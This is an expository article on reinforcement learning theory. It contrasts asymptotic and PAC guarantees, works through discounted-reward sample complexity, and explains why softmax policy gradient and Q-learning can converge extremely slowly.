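# What asymptotic correctness guarantees promise for agents deployed on finite data

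## Two kinds of promise: correct in the limit and probably correct after N samples

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns how to act by trying actions and recording what follows. The agent learns a policy, which is a rule for choosing the next action based on its current state or its history. Engineers use reinforcement learning to train robots and game-playing programs, and to fine-tune large language models.

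Two main kinds of theorem can show that such an algorithm works. An asymptotic guarantee establishes that the policy becomes optimal as the data grow without bound, but it doesn't specify how many samples are needed to get close. A PAC guarantee ("probably approximately correct") specifies in advance a number of samples after which the policy is very probably close to optimal. The early analyses of the core algorithms were mostly asymptotic. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, place the growth of finite-sample theory in the past one to two decades and add that sharp results still exist only for relatively basic settings. The difference matters in practice because every deployed agent has learned from a finite number N of samples, and an asymptotic guarantee alone doesn't establish how close to optimal its current policy is.

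### A small environment

The standard model of an environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a start state and, for each state and action, fixed probabilities of moving to each possible next state. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) uses an MDP with three states, g, h and q. The agent starts in g and should reach h. In g, action a₁ moves it to h with probability p, and action a₂ moves it to q with probability p. If the move fails, the agent stays in g. Once it enters h or q, it can never leave.

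A run of the agent traces an infinite path, such as g, g, g, h, h, h and so on. An objective is a function that assigns a score to each path. For the objective "eventually reach h", a path scores 1 if h occurs anywhere in it and 0 otherwise. The more usual objective in reinforcement learning adds up the rewards along the path, weighting a reward t steps into the future by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a number below 1. The value of a policy is its expected score, so for "eventually reach h" the value is the probability of reaching h.

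In the corridor, a policy that always plays a₁ has value 1, because the chance that the agent is still in g after t steps is (1−p)^t, which tends to zero, and the only exit it tries leads to h. Always playing a₂ has value 0. A policy that randomises at every step, playing a₁ with probability x, has value x, because that is the chance that the agent's eventual exit leads to h. These values are the same whether p is one in two or one in a million, although the agent takes far longer to leave g in the second case. The optimal value, written V⋆, is 1, and a policy is ε-optimal if its value is at least V⋆ − ε. The randomising policy is therefore 0.1-optimal when x is at least 0.9.

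Yang and colleagues pair this environment with a twin in which the two actions are swapped, so that a₂ leads to h and a₁ to q. Any policy's values in the two environments add up to 1, so no policy can be 0.1-optimal in both. To act well, an agent has to find out which environment it is in.

### What the learner may sample

*A Framework for Transforming Specifications in Reinforcement Learning* (Alur, Bansal and colleagues, 2021) sets out the usual assumptions about what a learning algorithm can access. The algorithm is given the states, the actions and the start state, but not the transition probabilities. It can only sample transitions, using a simulator with two functions. "Reset" returns the system to its start state, and "step" takes an action and returns a next state drawn from the true probabilities. The simulator may be the real system, such as a robot.

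Many theorems make the stronger assumption that the algorithm has a generative model, which returns an independent draw of the next state for any state and action it queries, however hard that state would be to reach by acting. Chi, Chen and Wei (2025), in *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, defend this assumption by arguing that good simulators exist for some applications, and that the idealised setting exposes the statistical limits of learning even where they don't. A learner with a generative model can do anything that a learner restricted to steps and resets can do, so an impossibility result for the first also applies to the second. A positive result for the generative model may not hold for an agent that has to reach each state by acting. There is even less reason to expect it to hold for offline learning, where the algorithm gets a fixed log of somebody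 else's behaviour and some states may hardly occur in it.

The meaning of "sample" varies. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (Li, 2025) counts single transitions for generative models and offline data, but whole episodes for most other forms of access. Two bounds can therefore differ by a factor of the episode length just because they use different units. Here, N is the number of transitions.

### The two definitions

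A learning algorithm interacts with the simulator and, after each step or reset, outputs its current estimate of the best policy. Call the n-th output πₙ and its value V(πₙ). Palasamudram, Svoboda and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reachability*, define the asymptotic guarantee as

V(πₙ) → V⋆ as n → ∞, with probability 1.

This means that for every tolerance ε, with probability 1, there is an iteration after which every output is ε-optimal. Q-learning, a classical algorithm that keeps a running estimate of how good each action is in each state, has this property for discounted rewards. The definition does not limit how late that iteration may come. An algorithm with this guarantee keeps it even if its first billion outputs are replaced with arbitrary policies, because a limit does not depend on any finite stretch of a sequence. Alur and colleagues observe that convergence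 can be arbitrarily slow and that its speed can depend on the transition probabilities.

For the PAC guarantee, the user first chooses a tolerance ε and a failure probability δ. After N transitions the algorithm must output a policy π such that

P( V(π) ≥ V⋆ − ε ) ≥ 1 − δ.

For sample efficiency, Yang and colleagues also require that N grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε, 1/δ, the number of states and the number of actions. The sample complexity is the smallest sufficient N as a function of these quantities.

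The outer probability is over the random training data. For an objective like "eventually reach h", the policy's value is also a probability, taken over its runs. Suppose ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and the optimal value is 1. Then, with probability at least 95%, training produces a policy that reaches h on at least 99% of its runs. In the remaining cases, up to 5%, the guarantee allows any policy, even one that never reaches h. Multiplying the two figures gives a lower bound of about 94% on the chance that a newly trained agent reaches h, but this bound doesn't distinguish an agent that fails occasionally from one that fails every time.

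### The chance of missing a rare event

One piece of arithmetic lies behind a large part of this subject. If an event has probability p in each trial, one trial misses it with probability 1−p. If the trials are independent, the probabilities multiply, and N trials all miss it with probability

(1−p)^N.

To bring this down to δ takes at least ln δ / ln(1−p) trials, which for small p is roughly (1/p)·ln(1/δ).

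If p is 0.001, the event has a 0.37 probability of never occurring in 1,000 trials, and it takes 2,995 trials to reduce that probability to 0.05. If p is 0.0001, the event has a 0.74 probability of never occurring in 2,995 trials, and it takes 29,956 trials to reduce that to 0.05.

In the corridor, every push on a door is such a trial. With probability (1−p)^N, all of a learner's first N pushes return it to g. This record is equally likely in the environment and in its twin, so the learner can do no better than guess. A single exit reveals which action leads to h. An obvious algorithm, then, is to keep pushing and output any policy until the first exit, and afterwards output the policy that always plays that action.

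### The order of the quantifiers

This algorithm has the asymptotic guarantee. For any p > 0, (1−p)^N tends to zero as N grows, so an exit eventually occurs with probability 1, and every output after it is exactly optimal.

It has no PAC guarantee. Suppose somebody proposes N = 2,995 for a failure probability of 5%. In a corridor with p = 0.0001 the learner will most likely still be guessing at that point. Raise N to 29,956, and a corridor with p = 0.00001 causes the same trouble. Each environment has an N that is large enough for it, and no N is large enough for all of them. In general:

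- Asymptotic: for every ε, every δ and every environment, there is an N after which the output is ε-optimal with probability at least 1−δ.
- PAC: for every ε and δ, there is an N that serves every environment with the given numbers of states and actions.

The first line follows from convergence with probability 1, so an asymptotic guarantee does provide a sample size of a sort. But this N depends on the environment, which the learner is trying to discover.

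That also explains which quantities may appear in a PAC bound. The user picks ε and δ, and the algorithm receives the states and actions as input. For discounted rewards, the discount factor may also appear, usually as the effective horizon 1/(1−γ), and *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (2026) studies sample complexity in these terms. Transition probabilities may not appear, because nobody could evaluate the bound to decide when to stop training. An engineer who knows something about them may use it, but the guarantee then covers fewer environments. If every door in the corridor is known to open with probability at least 0.001, then 2,995 pushes are enough for a 5% failure probability. Palasamudram and colleagues obtain an asymptotic guarantee by guessing ever smaller values for such a lower bound. Linear temporal logic is a formal language for requirements on infinite paths,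 and Yang and colleagues prove that the obstacle in the corridor also blocks every objective in this language whose truth no fixed number of steps can settle.

The corridor example makes the asymptotic guarantee look more useful than it may be elsewhere, because the learner can tell when it has become optimal. The first exit marks that moment, although nobody could have predicted when it would come. In a larger environment, there may always be some transition the agent has not yet seen, and the agent may become optimal without any visible event to show it.

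The same swap of quantifiers occurs in supervised learning, where an algorithm learns to label examples. *A Theory of Universal Learning* (Bousquet, Hanneke and colleagues, 2020) contrasts PAC bounds, which hold uniformly over all data distributions consistent with the problem, with "universal" rates, whose constants may differ from one distribution to the next. *Multiclass Learnability Beyond the PAC Framework* (2022) describes the step between them as a change in the quantifiers. The simplest example in Bousquet and colleagues' paper uses the same arithmetic. Take a finite set of K candidate classifiers, at least one of which makes no errors, and let e be the smallest error rate among the faulty ones. The chance that some faulty classifier labels all n training examples correctly is at most K(1−e)^n. This bound falls exponentially in n at a rate set by e, which depends on the unknown distribution.

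They argue for the weaker notion, correctness in the limit. A PAC bound lets the worst-case distribution change with the sample size, whereas a practitioner faces one fixed source of data and can keep collecting from it, and experiments often show errors falling much faster than PAC theory predicts. This is a good argument about how learning usually goes, but it doesn't establish how many samples are enough. They acknowledge that some problems require arbitrarily slow rates, and that the learner then cannot predict how fast it will converge. In supervised learning, a practitioner can often measure the error on held-out examples instead. That is harder for objectives on endless paths, because no finite test shows that an agent still in the corridor will never reach h.

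### Guarantees about the learning period

Both definitions concern the policy that training produces, while other guarantees, such as regret and mistake bounds, concern what the agent does as it learns. Regret is the sum, over all episodes so far, of the gap between the optimal value and the value of the policy the agent used. A mistake bound limits the number of episodes in which that gap exceeds ε. Some authors, including Alur and colleagues, call such a bound PAC. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, considers regret well suited to settings that tolerate occasional mistakes over a long period of use, but poorly suited to clinical trials or vehicle controllers.

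Dann, Lattimore and Brunskill (2017) show in *Unifying PAC and Regret* that a PAC guarantee does not imply convergence to an optimal policy. An algorithm that satisfies a mistake bound for one fixed ε may fall short of the optimum by ε/2 in every episode forever. Many algorithms do something like this by design, because they stop learning once they find an ε-optimal policy. Low regret does not imply convergence either. An algorithm can keep its regret small and still use the worst possible policy infinitely often, provided the occasions become rare enough. In medicine, this would mean that some patients continue to receive the worst available treatment indefinitely. The paper proposes a stronger criterion, Uniform-PAC, which requires the mistake bound to hold for all values of ε simultaneously with probability at least 1−δ. Uniform-PAC implies convergence to optimal policies with that same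 probability, as well as a bound on regret. The paper also gives an algorithm that meets this criterion when every episode has the same fixed length.

The guarantee that matters for a deployed agent depends on whether the agent keeps learning. If its engineers freeze the policy at deployment, the relevant guarantee is the one on the policy after N samples. If the agent keeps learning, the mistakes it makes while learning can harm its users, so a bound on regret or on the number of mistakes also matters for safety.

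## Discounted reward: an infinite horizon that can be learned from finite data

In the corridor, "eventually reach h" gives full credit for reaching h no matter how late, so no sample size is enough for every corridor. Discounted reward also scores infinite paths, but it gives late events so little weight that a learner can ignore them with a known limit on the error, which is enough for a PAC guarantee.

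### Cutting off the tail

If each step pays a reward between 0 and 1, a path scores at most 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1−γ), which is 100 when γ = 0.99. Starting the same sum at step H gives the most that everything from step H onwards can contribute:

γ^H + γ^(H+1) + … = γ^H/(1−γ).

At γ = 0.99, a tail of 1 is 1% of the largest possible score. If the user tolerates that tail, 0.99^H must be at most 0.01, and the smallest such H is 459. Rewards from step 459 onwards can change the score by at most 1, whatever the transition probabilities are. Reducing the tail to 0.1 takes only 229 more steps, because the tail shrinks geometrically.

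To see what this does to the corridor, let every step in h pay 1 and every other step pay 0. The best policy still always plays a₁, and its value from g is now

γp / ((1−γ)(1−γ(1−p))).

At γ = 0.99 this comes to 98 if p is one half, but only 0.98 if p is 0.0001. So if p is 0.0001 or less, every policy is within 1 of optimal, including the one that always pushes the wrong door. If p is larger, 29,956 pushes reveal the right door with probability at least 95%. The same sample size therefore works for every corridor, as a PAC guarantee requires. In the slowest corridors, though, the learner meets the guarantee without finding out which door leads to h, because discounting makes that knowledge worth very little.

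### The general condition

Yang, Littman and Carbin (2023), in *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives Are PAC-Learnable*, extend the truncation argument to prove that every uniformly continuous objective is PAC-learnable. An objective is uniformly continuous if, for each ε > 0, there is a number of steps H such that any two infinite paths with the same first H steps have scores within ε of each other. Discounted reward meets this condition, with H as computed above. "Eventually reach h" fails it because, for every H, a path that stays in g for H steps and then enters h scores 1, while a path that stays in g forever scores 0.

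The condition concerns only the scoring function, so checking it doesn't require analysing an environment or an algorithm. Their definition of PAC-learnable is more permissive than the one in their 2021 paper because it no longer requires N to be polynomial.

The proof constructs a learner that first chooses a small error ε′ and the corresponding H, then replaces the objective with one that depends only on the first H steps. To score a prefix of length H, the learner extends it by repeating an arbitrary state and action forever, then applies the original objective to the extended path. By uniform continuity, the new score is within ε′ of the original on every path.

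The truncated score may still depend on the whole history, whereas standard algorithms need a reward that depends on the current state. The proof therefore treats each history of up to H steps as a separate state. The reward is zero for histories shorter than H and equals the truncated score for histories of length H. This gives an ordinary MDP that ends after H steps, which an existing algorithm with a PAC guarantee for such problems can solve. Yang and colleagues use ORLC, which Dann, Li and colleagues published in 2019.

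The proof sets ε′ = ε/2, but three errors of size ε′ can add up: truncation may overestimate the value of the learned policy, it may underestimate the value of the best policy, and ORLC has its own tolerance. Setting ε′ = ε/3 is safe, and the rest of the proof still holds.

The theorem is useful for deciding whether an objective is learnable at all, but the resulting sample size, though finite, is useless in practice. With three states and two actions there are 6^459 histories of length 459, a number with 358 digits. For problems that end after H steps, Steier gives the best rate as on the order of SAH³/ε² episodes, with S states and A actions, and S here would be that 358-digit number. Discounted reward doesn't need this construction, because each reward depends only on the current state and action.

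A second version of the theorem also makes the learner computable. An objective is computable if a program can read a path step by step and, for every n, output a number within 2^−n of the path's score. The program must stop after finitely many steps, so it reads only a finite prefix. To find H, a search runs the program on all prefixes of length 1, then length 2, and so on, until it reaches a length at which the program never needs to read past the end. Every computable objective is therefore uniformly continuous, and a computer can carry out the whole construction.

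Yang and colleagues apply this to three objectives whose learnability had been unknown. One is the reward machine, which Camacho and colleagues introduced in 2019. It is a finite automaton that reads labels such as "fire" and "goal" along the path and gives discounted rewards that depend on what has happened so far, for example 1 for reaching the goal if the agent has never touched fire. The truncation argument also applies here, with the tail multiplied by the largest reward.

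Another comes from Bozkurt and colleagues (2020), who translate a formula of linear temporal logic into an automaton and reward the agent each time the automaton enters an accepting state. Their objective has two discount factors, one for accepting states and one for the rest. The best policy for this objective becomes the best policy for the formula only in a limit that no actual choice of discount factors reaches. The PAC guarantee therefore applies to the substitute objective at the chosen discount factors, not to the formula itself.

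The remaining objective is geometric linear temporal logic, due to Littman and colleagues (2017). The paper's longer version, *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (2023), contains the proof. In this logic, each "always" or "eventually" has a fixed probability of expiring at each step, so "always avoid lava" becomes "avoid lava until a random expiry". Once all the operators in a formula expire at the same step, later events cannot affect its truth. If a formula has two operators and each expires with probability 0.01 per step, both expire at the same step with probability 0.0001. The proof then needs an H of about 46,050 to fix the score to within 0.01.

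Uniform continuity is sufficient for learnability but not necessary. The longer version gives an objective that scores 0 on the single path abaabaaab…, where the runs of a's keep getting longer, and 1 on every other path. This objective is not continuous, because a path that follows the pattern for any number of steps and then leaves it scores 1. But a memoryless policy in a finite environment produces the 0-scoring path with probability zero, so a learner can output any such policy without collecting data. The example is contrived, and the authors conjecture that their condition covers most, if not all, PAC-learnable objectives in the literature.

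### How much data discounted reward takes

For discounted reward with finitely many states and actions, a very simple method is close to the best possible. The plug-in method draws n next states from a generative model for every pair of a state and an action, uses the observed frequencies as transition probabilities, and computes the best policy for this estimated MDP. Zurek and Chen (2026), in *Bellman Residual Bracketing*, prove that the resulting policy is ε-optimal from every state, with probability at least 1−δ, if the total number of samples is

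N = SA · ⌈ 37² · ln(16SA/δ) / ((1−γ)³ε²) ⌉.

For an MDP with 10 states, 4 actions and δ = 0.05, the formula gives these values:

| γ | Largest possible value | N for ε = 1 | N for ε = 1% of the largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 5.2 × 10⁸ | 5.2 × 10¹⁰ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 5.2 × 10¹¹ | 5.2 × 10¹¹ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 5.2 × 10¹⁴ | 5.2 × 10¹² |

Making the effective horizon 1/(1−γ) ten times longer multiplies N by 1,000 if ε stays the same. Part of that increase comes from the fixed ε becoming a stricter relative tolerance, because an error of 1 is 10% of the largest value at γ = 0.9 and only 0.1% at γ = 0.999. If ε is a fixed percentage of the largest value, N grows in proportion to the horizon.

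Chen and colleagues use a two-state example to explain the cube in the formula. In one state the agent has a single action and earns 1 per step, but at each step it may fall into the other state, where it earns nothing from then on. For γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, they compare a version in which the probability of falling is 0.00337 with one in which it is 0.00300. The values are about 75 and 77, so estimating the value to within 1 requires telling the versions apart. In 3,000 samples the agent falls about 10 times in one version and 9 times in the other, and these counts are too close to show which version produced them.

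The proof shows that with up to 0.003/((1−γ)³ε²) samples per state, which is 3,000 here, any estimator will be off by more than ε with probability above 10% in at least one version. In general, the probability of falling is about (1−γ)/3 and differs between versions by an amount on the order of (1−γ)²ε. The number of samples needed to detect that difference is on the order of the probability divided by the square of the difference, which is 1/((1−γ)³ε²). The argument holds for tolerances below about 3% of the largest value.

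The upper and lower bounds thus grow in the same way with γ and ε, but their constants differ greatly. For the two-state example with δ = 0.1, Zurek and Chen's formula gives 7.9 billion samples per state, about 2.6 million times the lower bound. The table therefore shows how many samples are guaranteed to suffice, but it is probably a very poor estimate of how many a particular agent needs.

Researchers took about 27 years to reach this result. *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model is Minimax Optimal* (2019) lists a 1999 bound by Kearns and Singh with (1−γ)⁷ in the denominator, which at γ = 0.99 makes it 100 million times larger than (1−γ)³ would. Azar and Munos (2012), in *On the Sample Complexity of Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model*, obtained the cube for estimating how good each action is. The 2019 paper obtained it for learning a policy, but only for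 ε up to 1/√(1−γ). In 2020, Gen Li and colleagues removed that limit by adding small random perturbations to the rewards. Zurek and Chen showed in 2025 that the perturbations are unnecessary, but their bound had larger logarithmic factors. Their 2026 result removes the excess.

Zurek and Chen also report gaps in the proof of a 2013 lower bound that Chen and colleagues credit as the first tight one. They prove a replacement for learners that fix the number of samples per state and action in advance, and the number of samples those learners need is now known up to constant factors. For learners that choose each sample based on earlier ones, the known lower bound has a slightly smaller logarithm, which leaves a small gap between the upper and lower bounds.

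Some environments require fewer samples than the worst case. *Optimal Sample Complexity of Stable Discounted Markov Decision Processes* (2023) considers environments where the starting state stops mattering within a known mixing time, and replaces one of the three factors 1/(1−γ) with that time. *Span-Based Optimal Sample Complexity for Average Reward MDPs* (2023) gets a similar reduction when the choice of starting state makes little difference to the total reward an agent can collect. In the two-state example, an agent that starts in the wrong state loses three quarters of the largest possible value, so the reduction disappears.

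All these bounds assume a generative model. An agent that has to reach states by acting can end its episodes after H = 459 steps and use an algorithm for fixed-length problems. For the 10-state MDP, Steier's rate then gives about 3.9 billion episodes at ε = 1, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The bounds also assume a separate table entry for each state. Engineers mostly train neural networks instead, often with policy gradient methods, which can be far slower even on small discounted problems.

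### Late harm

Discounting reduces the weight of late harms as well as late rewards. At γ = 0.99, a loss of 1 at step 1,000 has weight 0.99^1000, or about 0.00004. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, receiving no reward from step 1,000 onward lowers the agent's score by at most about 0.0043 out of 100. At the tolerance of 1 used above, a policy that acts optimally for 459 steps and then receives no further reward still counts as near-optimal. Step 1,000 may also come soon, since a robot that makes ten decisions a second reaches it in 100 seconds.

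More data doesn't necessarily help an agent avoid ruin. Suppose a shortcut adds 0.01 to the reward in the first step but leads to ruin at step 1,000. The optimal policy takes the shortcut, because 0.01 is more than the discounted loss of 0.0043. An agent with unlimited data would learn to take it too, so an asymptotic guarantee offers no protection.

An engineer might respond by attaching a large penalty to the disaster. A penalty at step 1,000 would have to be about 23,000 to outweigh one unit of reward now. The sample bounds assume rewards between 0 and 1, so the engineer would have to rescale all rewards by that factor, which would multiply N by its square, more than 500 million. Raising γ to 0.999 would increase N by less and give step 1,000 a weight of 0.37, but step 10,000 would then have the negligible weight that step 1,000 had before.

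*Planning or Learning* (2026) reports a case of this kind from machine maintenance, where an agent decides when to service bearings. A deep Q-network (Q-learning with a neural network) learned never to do maintenance. Failures typically came long after the effective horizon, so preventing them was worth almost nothing compared with the immediate cost of a service. The network behaved much the same at γ = 0.999, although its results began to vary between runs when a failure cost 10,000. Discounting is a plausible explanation but may not be the only one. PPO, a policy gradient method, had fewer failures on the same task and didn't collapse to the same degree, although its overall costs were higher.

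A policy that is optimal under discounting can also leave a task undone. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based Planning* (2026) gives an example in which an agent can either reach its goal in five steps that cost 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, or circle at a cost of 1 per step. Without discounting, reaching the goal costs 15 and circling forever has infinite cost. With a discount factor of 0.9, reaching the goal costs 11.4 and circling forever costs 10, so the optimal policy never reaches the goal. Raising the factor to 0.92 makes reaching the goal optimal, but the threshold depends on the costs, and in a learning problem the engineer may not know how far away the goal is.

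One remedy is to keep harms out of the discounted sum. The agent in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) estimates reward and the expected number of rule violations separately. It narrows its choice to the actions with the fewest expected violations, then picks the one with the most reward. The violation count is undiscounted, so distant violations count as much as near ones. This probably describes what people want from a safe agent better than a discounted penalty does. But a violation just after step H changes the count by 1 however large H is, so the count is not uniformly continuous and the theorem above doesn't apply.

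### The case for discounting

Discounting can represent uncertainty about when a run will end, rather than short-sightedness. Suppose that after each step the run ends with probability 1−γ, independently of what the agent does. *Safe Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Information Space Reachability* (2026) defines a discounted safety value and shows that it equals the probability that the agent commits no violation before such a run ends.

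At γ = 0.99 such a run lasts 100 steps on average, and the chance that it is still going at step 1,000 is 0.00004, which is also the weight given to a harm at that step. This weight is correct for a system that stops at random at about this rate, but too small for one that its owners intend to run for 10,000 steps. The choice of γ should therefore depend on the expected length of deployment.

Discounting also preserves some yes-or-no facts, such as whether a policy has any chance of reaching a target region without a violation on the way. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that a policy's discounted value for this task is positive exactly when its undiscounted value is, so an exact discounted solution identifies correctly which policies have a chance. But discounting favours early arrival, so it can rank a policy above one that is more likely to arrive safely.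 At γ = 0.99, a policy that is certain to arrive safely after 200 steps has a discounted value of 0.13, while one that arrives at once with probability 0.2, and otherwise never, has a value of 0.2. A learned estimate may not show even that a policy has a chance, because a safe arrival at step 1,000 has a value of 0.00004, which an estimate with an error of 0.01 cannot distinguish from zero. Alur, Bansal and colleagues proved in 2021 that no choice of rewards and discount factor reproduces "eventually reach" faithfully in every environment.

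A high enough discount factor γ can still serve long-run goals in many environments. Zurek and Chen show that the plug-in method with a suitably tuned γ finds a policy with near-optimal average reward per step over an endless run, using the fewest samples possible up to a constant factor. The right γ depends on how much an agent can lose by starting in a bad state, so the engineer needs a bound on that loss before choosing γ.

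## Policy gradient: proved to converge, but sometimes far too slowly

The plug-in method's PAC guarantee for discounted reward doesn't automatically apply to other algorithms. The basic policy gradient method, for example, provably converges to an optimal policy for discounted reward, but in some environments it provably needs more iterations than any computer could run, even with perfect information about the environment.

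### The update

A policy gradient method changes the policy in small steps, each in the direction that raises its value fastest. The softmax version keeps a number θ(s,a) for every state s and action a, and plays a in s with probability

π(a|s) = exp θ(s,a) / Σ_b exp θ(s,b).

With step size η, one iteration changes θ(s,a) by

η · d(s) · π(a|s) · A(s,a) / (1−γ).

Here d(s) is the discounted share of time the agent spends in s. The advantage A(s,a) is how much more reward the agent would expect from playing a once in s and then following its policy than from following the policy from the start. Because π(a|s) is a factor in the gradient, the best action's parameter hardly moves if the policy hardly ever plays that action, however large its advantage.

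*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) gives an example with one state and three actions, whose rewards are 1.0, 0.9 and 0.1. If the policy starts with probabilities 0.05, 0.01 and 0.94, it is close to optimal after 100 iterations. If the first two probabilities are swapped, it needs more than 7,000 iterations just to get away from a suboptimal action. In the first iteration of the slow run, the parameter of the 0.9 action grows by 0.015 and that of the best action by only 0.0034, so the policy shifts towards the 0.9 action. Once the policy chooses that action nearly always, the best action's parameter grows very slowly, because its update is proportional to its advantage, which is only 0.1, multiplied by its tiny probability.

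### From a limit to a rate

Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (*On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*, 2019) proved that the value of the softmax policy converges to the optimum from every state. They assume exact gradients, a step size of at most (1−γ)³/8, and a positive probability of starting training runs in each state. The proof shows that the value at each state never decreases, so it must converge, and then derives a contradiction from any limit below the optimum. The proof doesn't bound how long convergence takes, and they conjectured that it is exponentially slow in quantities such as the number of states.

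Mei and colleagues then proved a rate. After t iterations, the gap to the optimal value is at most

16 · S · D² · M / (c² (1−γ)⁶ t),

where S is the number of states and M is 1 divided by the smallest starting probability. D measures how much more time the optimal policy spends in some state than the starting distribution gives it, and is at least 1. The remaining constant, c, is the smallest probability that the policy gives to the optimal action in any state at any iteration.

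Nobody can use this bound as a finite-time guarantee before training, because c depends on iterations that have not happened yet. The proof that c is above zero relies on the limit theorem, by which the probability of the optimal action tends to 1 and so cannot also approach 0. The value of c varies by environment, and the theorem provides no single value that works for all of them. For 10 equally likely starting states, γ = 0.99 and D = 1, the bound guarantees a gap of at most 1 after 1.6 × 10¹⁷ iterations if c is 0.1, and after 1.6 × 10²¹ if c is 0.001.

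A uniform starting policy solves the problem when there is only one state, but it is not enough when there are many. For the one-state case, Mei and colleagues show that c is at least 1/K for K actions and that the gap is at most 5K²/t after t iterations, so with three actions, reaching a gap of 0.01 takes at most 4,500 iterations.

### A chain that takes too long

In *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2021) constructed an environment that confirms the conjecture. Its core is a chain of numbered positions, at most 18 when γ = 0.99, and the agent moves from higher numbers to lower ones. At each position from 3 upwards, it can stop for a reward of about 0.5 or continue for no immediate reward. If it continues, it passes through an intermediate state, where it can again stop for about 0.5, before reaching the next position. The run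 ends at positions 2 and 1, where one action gives a reward of nearly 1 and the other nearly −1. The optimal policy always continues and then takes the good action, for a value of at least 2/3 from anywhere on the chain.

At first the policy is uniform, so position 2 is worth 0 and the intermediate state before it is worth about 0.25. An agent at position 3 therefore does better by stopping for 0.5 than by continuing. Continuing has a negative advantage, so the update keeps lowering its probability until the policy has improved further along the chain. By then the probability is so small that the update can barely raise it, even though continuing is now the best choice. The same happens at each earlier position, after a longer delay.

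Each position also has a gamble, which pays about 0.5 and usually ends the run, but with a small probability moves the agent two positions along. The gamble makes the delay grow faster. Suppose the policy takes t iterations to improve at position s−2. Leaving out constants, the parameter for continuing at position s has by then fallen to about −½ ln t. The gamble now becomes slightly better than stopping, and the parameter for stopping falls to a similar level. The three parameters always add up to zero, so the gamble's parameter is about ln t. The probability of continuing is then roughly

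e^(−½ ln t) / e^(ln t) = t^(−1.5),

and the time needed to recover is proportional to its inverse, t^1.5.

If we ignore constants and position 1 takes a million iterations, position 3 takes a billion, position 5 about 3 × 10¹³, position 7 about 2 × 10²⁰ and position 9 about 2 × 10³⁰. Li and colleagues make the starting figure large by including many copies of positions 1 and 2. The agent seldom visits any one copy, so the policy there takes on the order of S/η iterations to improve.

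The theorem covers every γ between 0.96 and 1, every step size below (1−γ)²/5 and every S of at least c₃/(1−γ)⁶. For each such combination there is an environment with at most three actions per state in which the method needs at least

(c₁/η) · S^(2^(c₂/(1−γ)))

iterations to bring the average gap down to 0.07. The numbers c₁, c₂ and c₃ are the same for all these environments. Because the horizon appears in an exponent of an exponent, doubling it squares the power of S: if the power is 4 at γ = 0.99, it is 16 at γ = 0.995.

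Li and colleagues omit the constants' values, calling them "not informative". The parameter ranges in their proof put c₃ above 10³⁷, so at γ = 0.99 the theorem applies only to environments with more than 10⁴⁹ states, too many for any computer to store a policy. These constants are probably very loose, and the mechanism that slows convergence doesn't depend on them. But the theorem gives no iteration count for an environment of realistic size. It rules out a general guarantee of fast convergence, but doesn't show how often engineers meet environments where convergence is this slow. It also assumes a constant step size, and Li and colleagues suggest that adaptive step sizes might help.

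### Lack of data and lack of computation

The lower bound holds for exact gradients, which a learner could estimate perfectly only by averaging infinitely many runs before each update. Collecting more data per update therefore brings the learner closer to the exact updates that converge slowly. Training also starts in all states with equal probability, so poor exploration does not explain the slowness.

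Unlike the chain, the corridor was hard because the data don't show which door is right until the first exit. In the chain, the information is available, but the algorithm uses it badly. Anyone who knew the transition probabilities could solve the chain by working backwards from its end. An engineer can replace a slow algorithm, but a shortage of data requires collecting more or assuming more about the environment.

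Agarwal and colleagues draw the same distinction for another chain, using a policy whose parameters are its action probabilities. With 602 states and γ = 600/601, any policy that moves forward with probability below 1/4 in every state has a gradient smaller than 10⁻⁷¹, yet its value is at least 75 below the optimum. The chain is hard for methods that search for a small gradient, because almost any starting policy already has one. Algorithms that explore systematically, beginning with Kearns and Singh's E³ in 2002, need only polynomially many samples on this chain.

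### Step sizes in Q-learning

Q-learning can be just as slow, depending on a choice that its convergence theorem leaves open. After an agent plays a in s, receives reward r and lands in s′, the algorithm replaces its estimate Q(s,a) with

(1−α) · Q(s,a) + α · (r + γ · max_b Q(s′,b)).

The estimates converge to the correct values with probability 1 if the algorithm keeps updating every pair, and if the step sizes α sum to infinity while their squares have a finite sum. For the t-th update of a pair, α = 1/t and α = 1/t^0.6 both qualify. Even-Dar and Mansour (2003), in *Learning Rates for Q-learning*, proved that with 1/t^ω, for ω strictly between 1/2 and 1, the time to converge is polynomial in 1/(1−γ). With 1/t it is exponential, and they give an example where exponential time can't be avoided.

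An environment with one state, one action and no reward is enough to see why. Suppose the estimate starts at 1, although the correct value is 0. Each update multiplies the error by 1 − α(1−γ), and halving it takes this many updates:

| Step size | γ = 0.9 | γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/t | 527 | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| 1/t^0.6 | 23 | 4,300 |
| 1/(1+(1−γ)t) | 10 | 100 |

The convergence theorem covers all three schedules, but with 1/t the steps become small long before the estimate has had time to move. Szepesvári (1997), in *The Asymptotic Convergence-Rate of Q-learning*, had already found that for long horizons the error shrinks like t^(−R(1−γ)), where R is the sampling frequency of the rarest state-action pair divided by that of the most common. At γ = 0.99, even with equal frequencies, halving the error requires 2¹⁰⁰ times as many updates.

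Noise is the reason for shrinking the steps, and this example has none. For noisy problems, *Stochastic approximation with cone-contractive operators* (2019) analyses a rescaled linear schedule like the one in the last row and predicts on the order of 1/((1−γ)⁴ε²) iterations on a hard example. This is 1/(1−γ) times the plug-in method's rate, and comes to 10⁸ for γ = 0.99 and ε = 1.

### Faster updates

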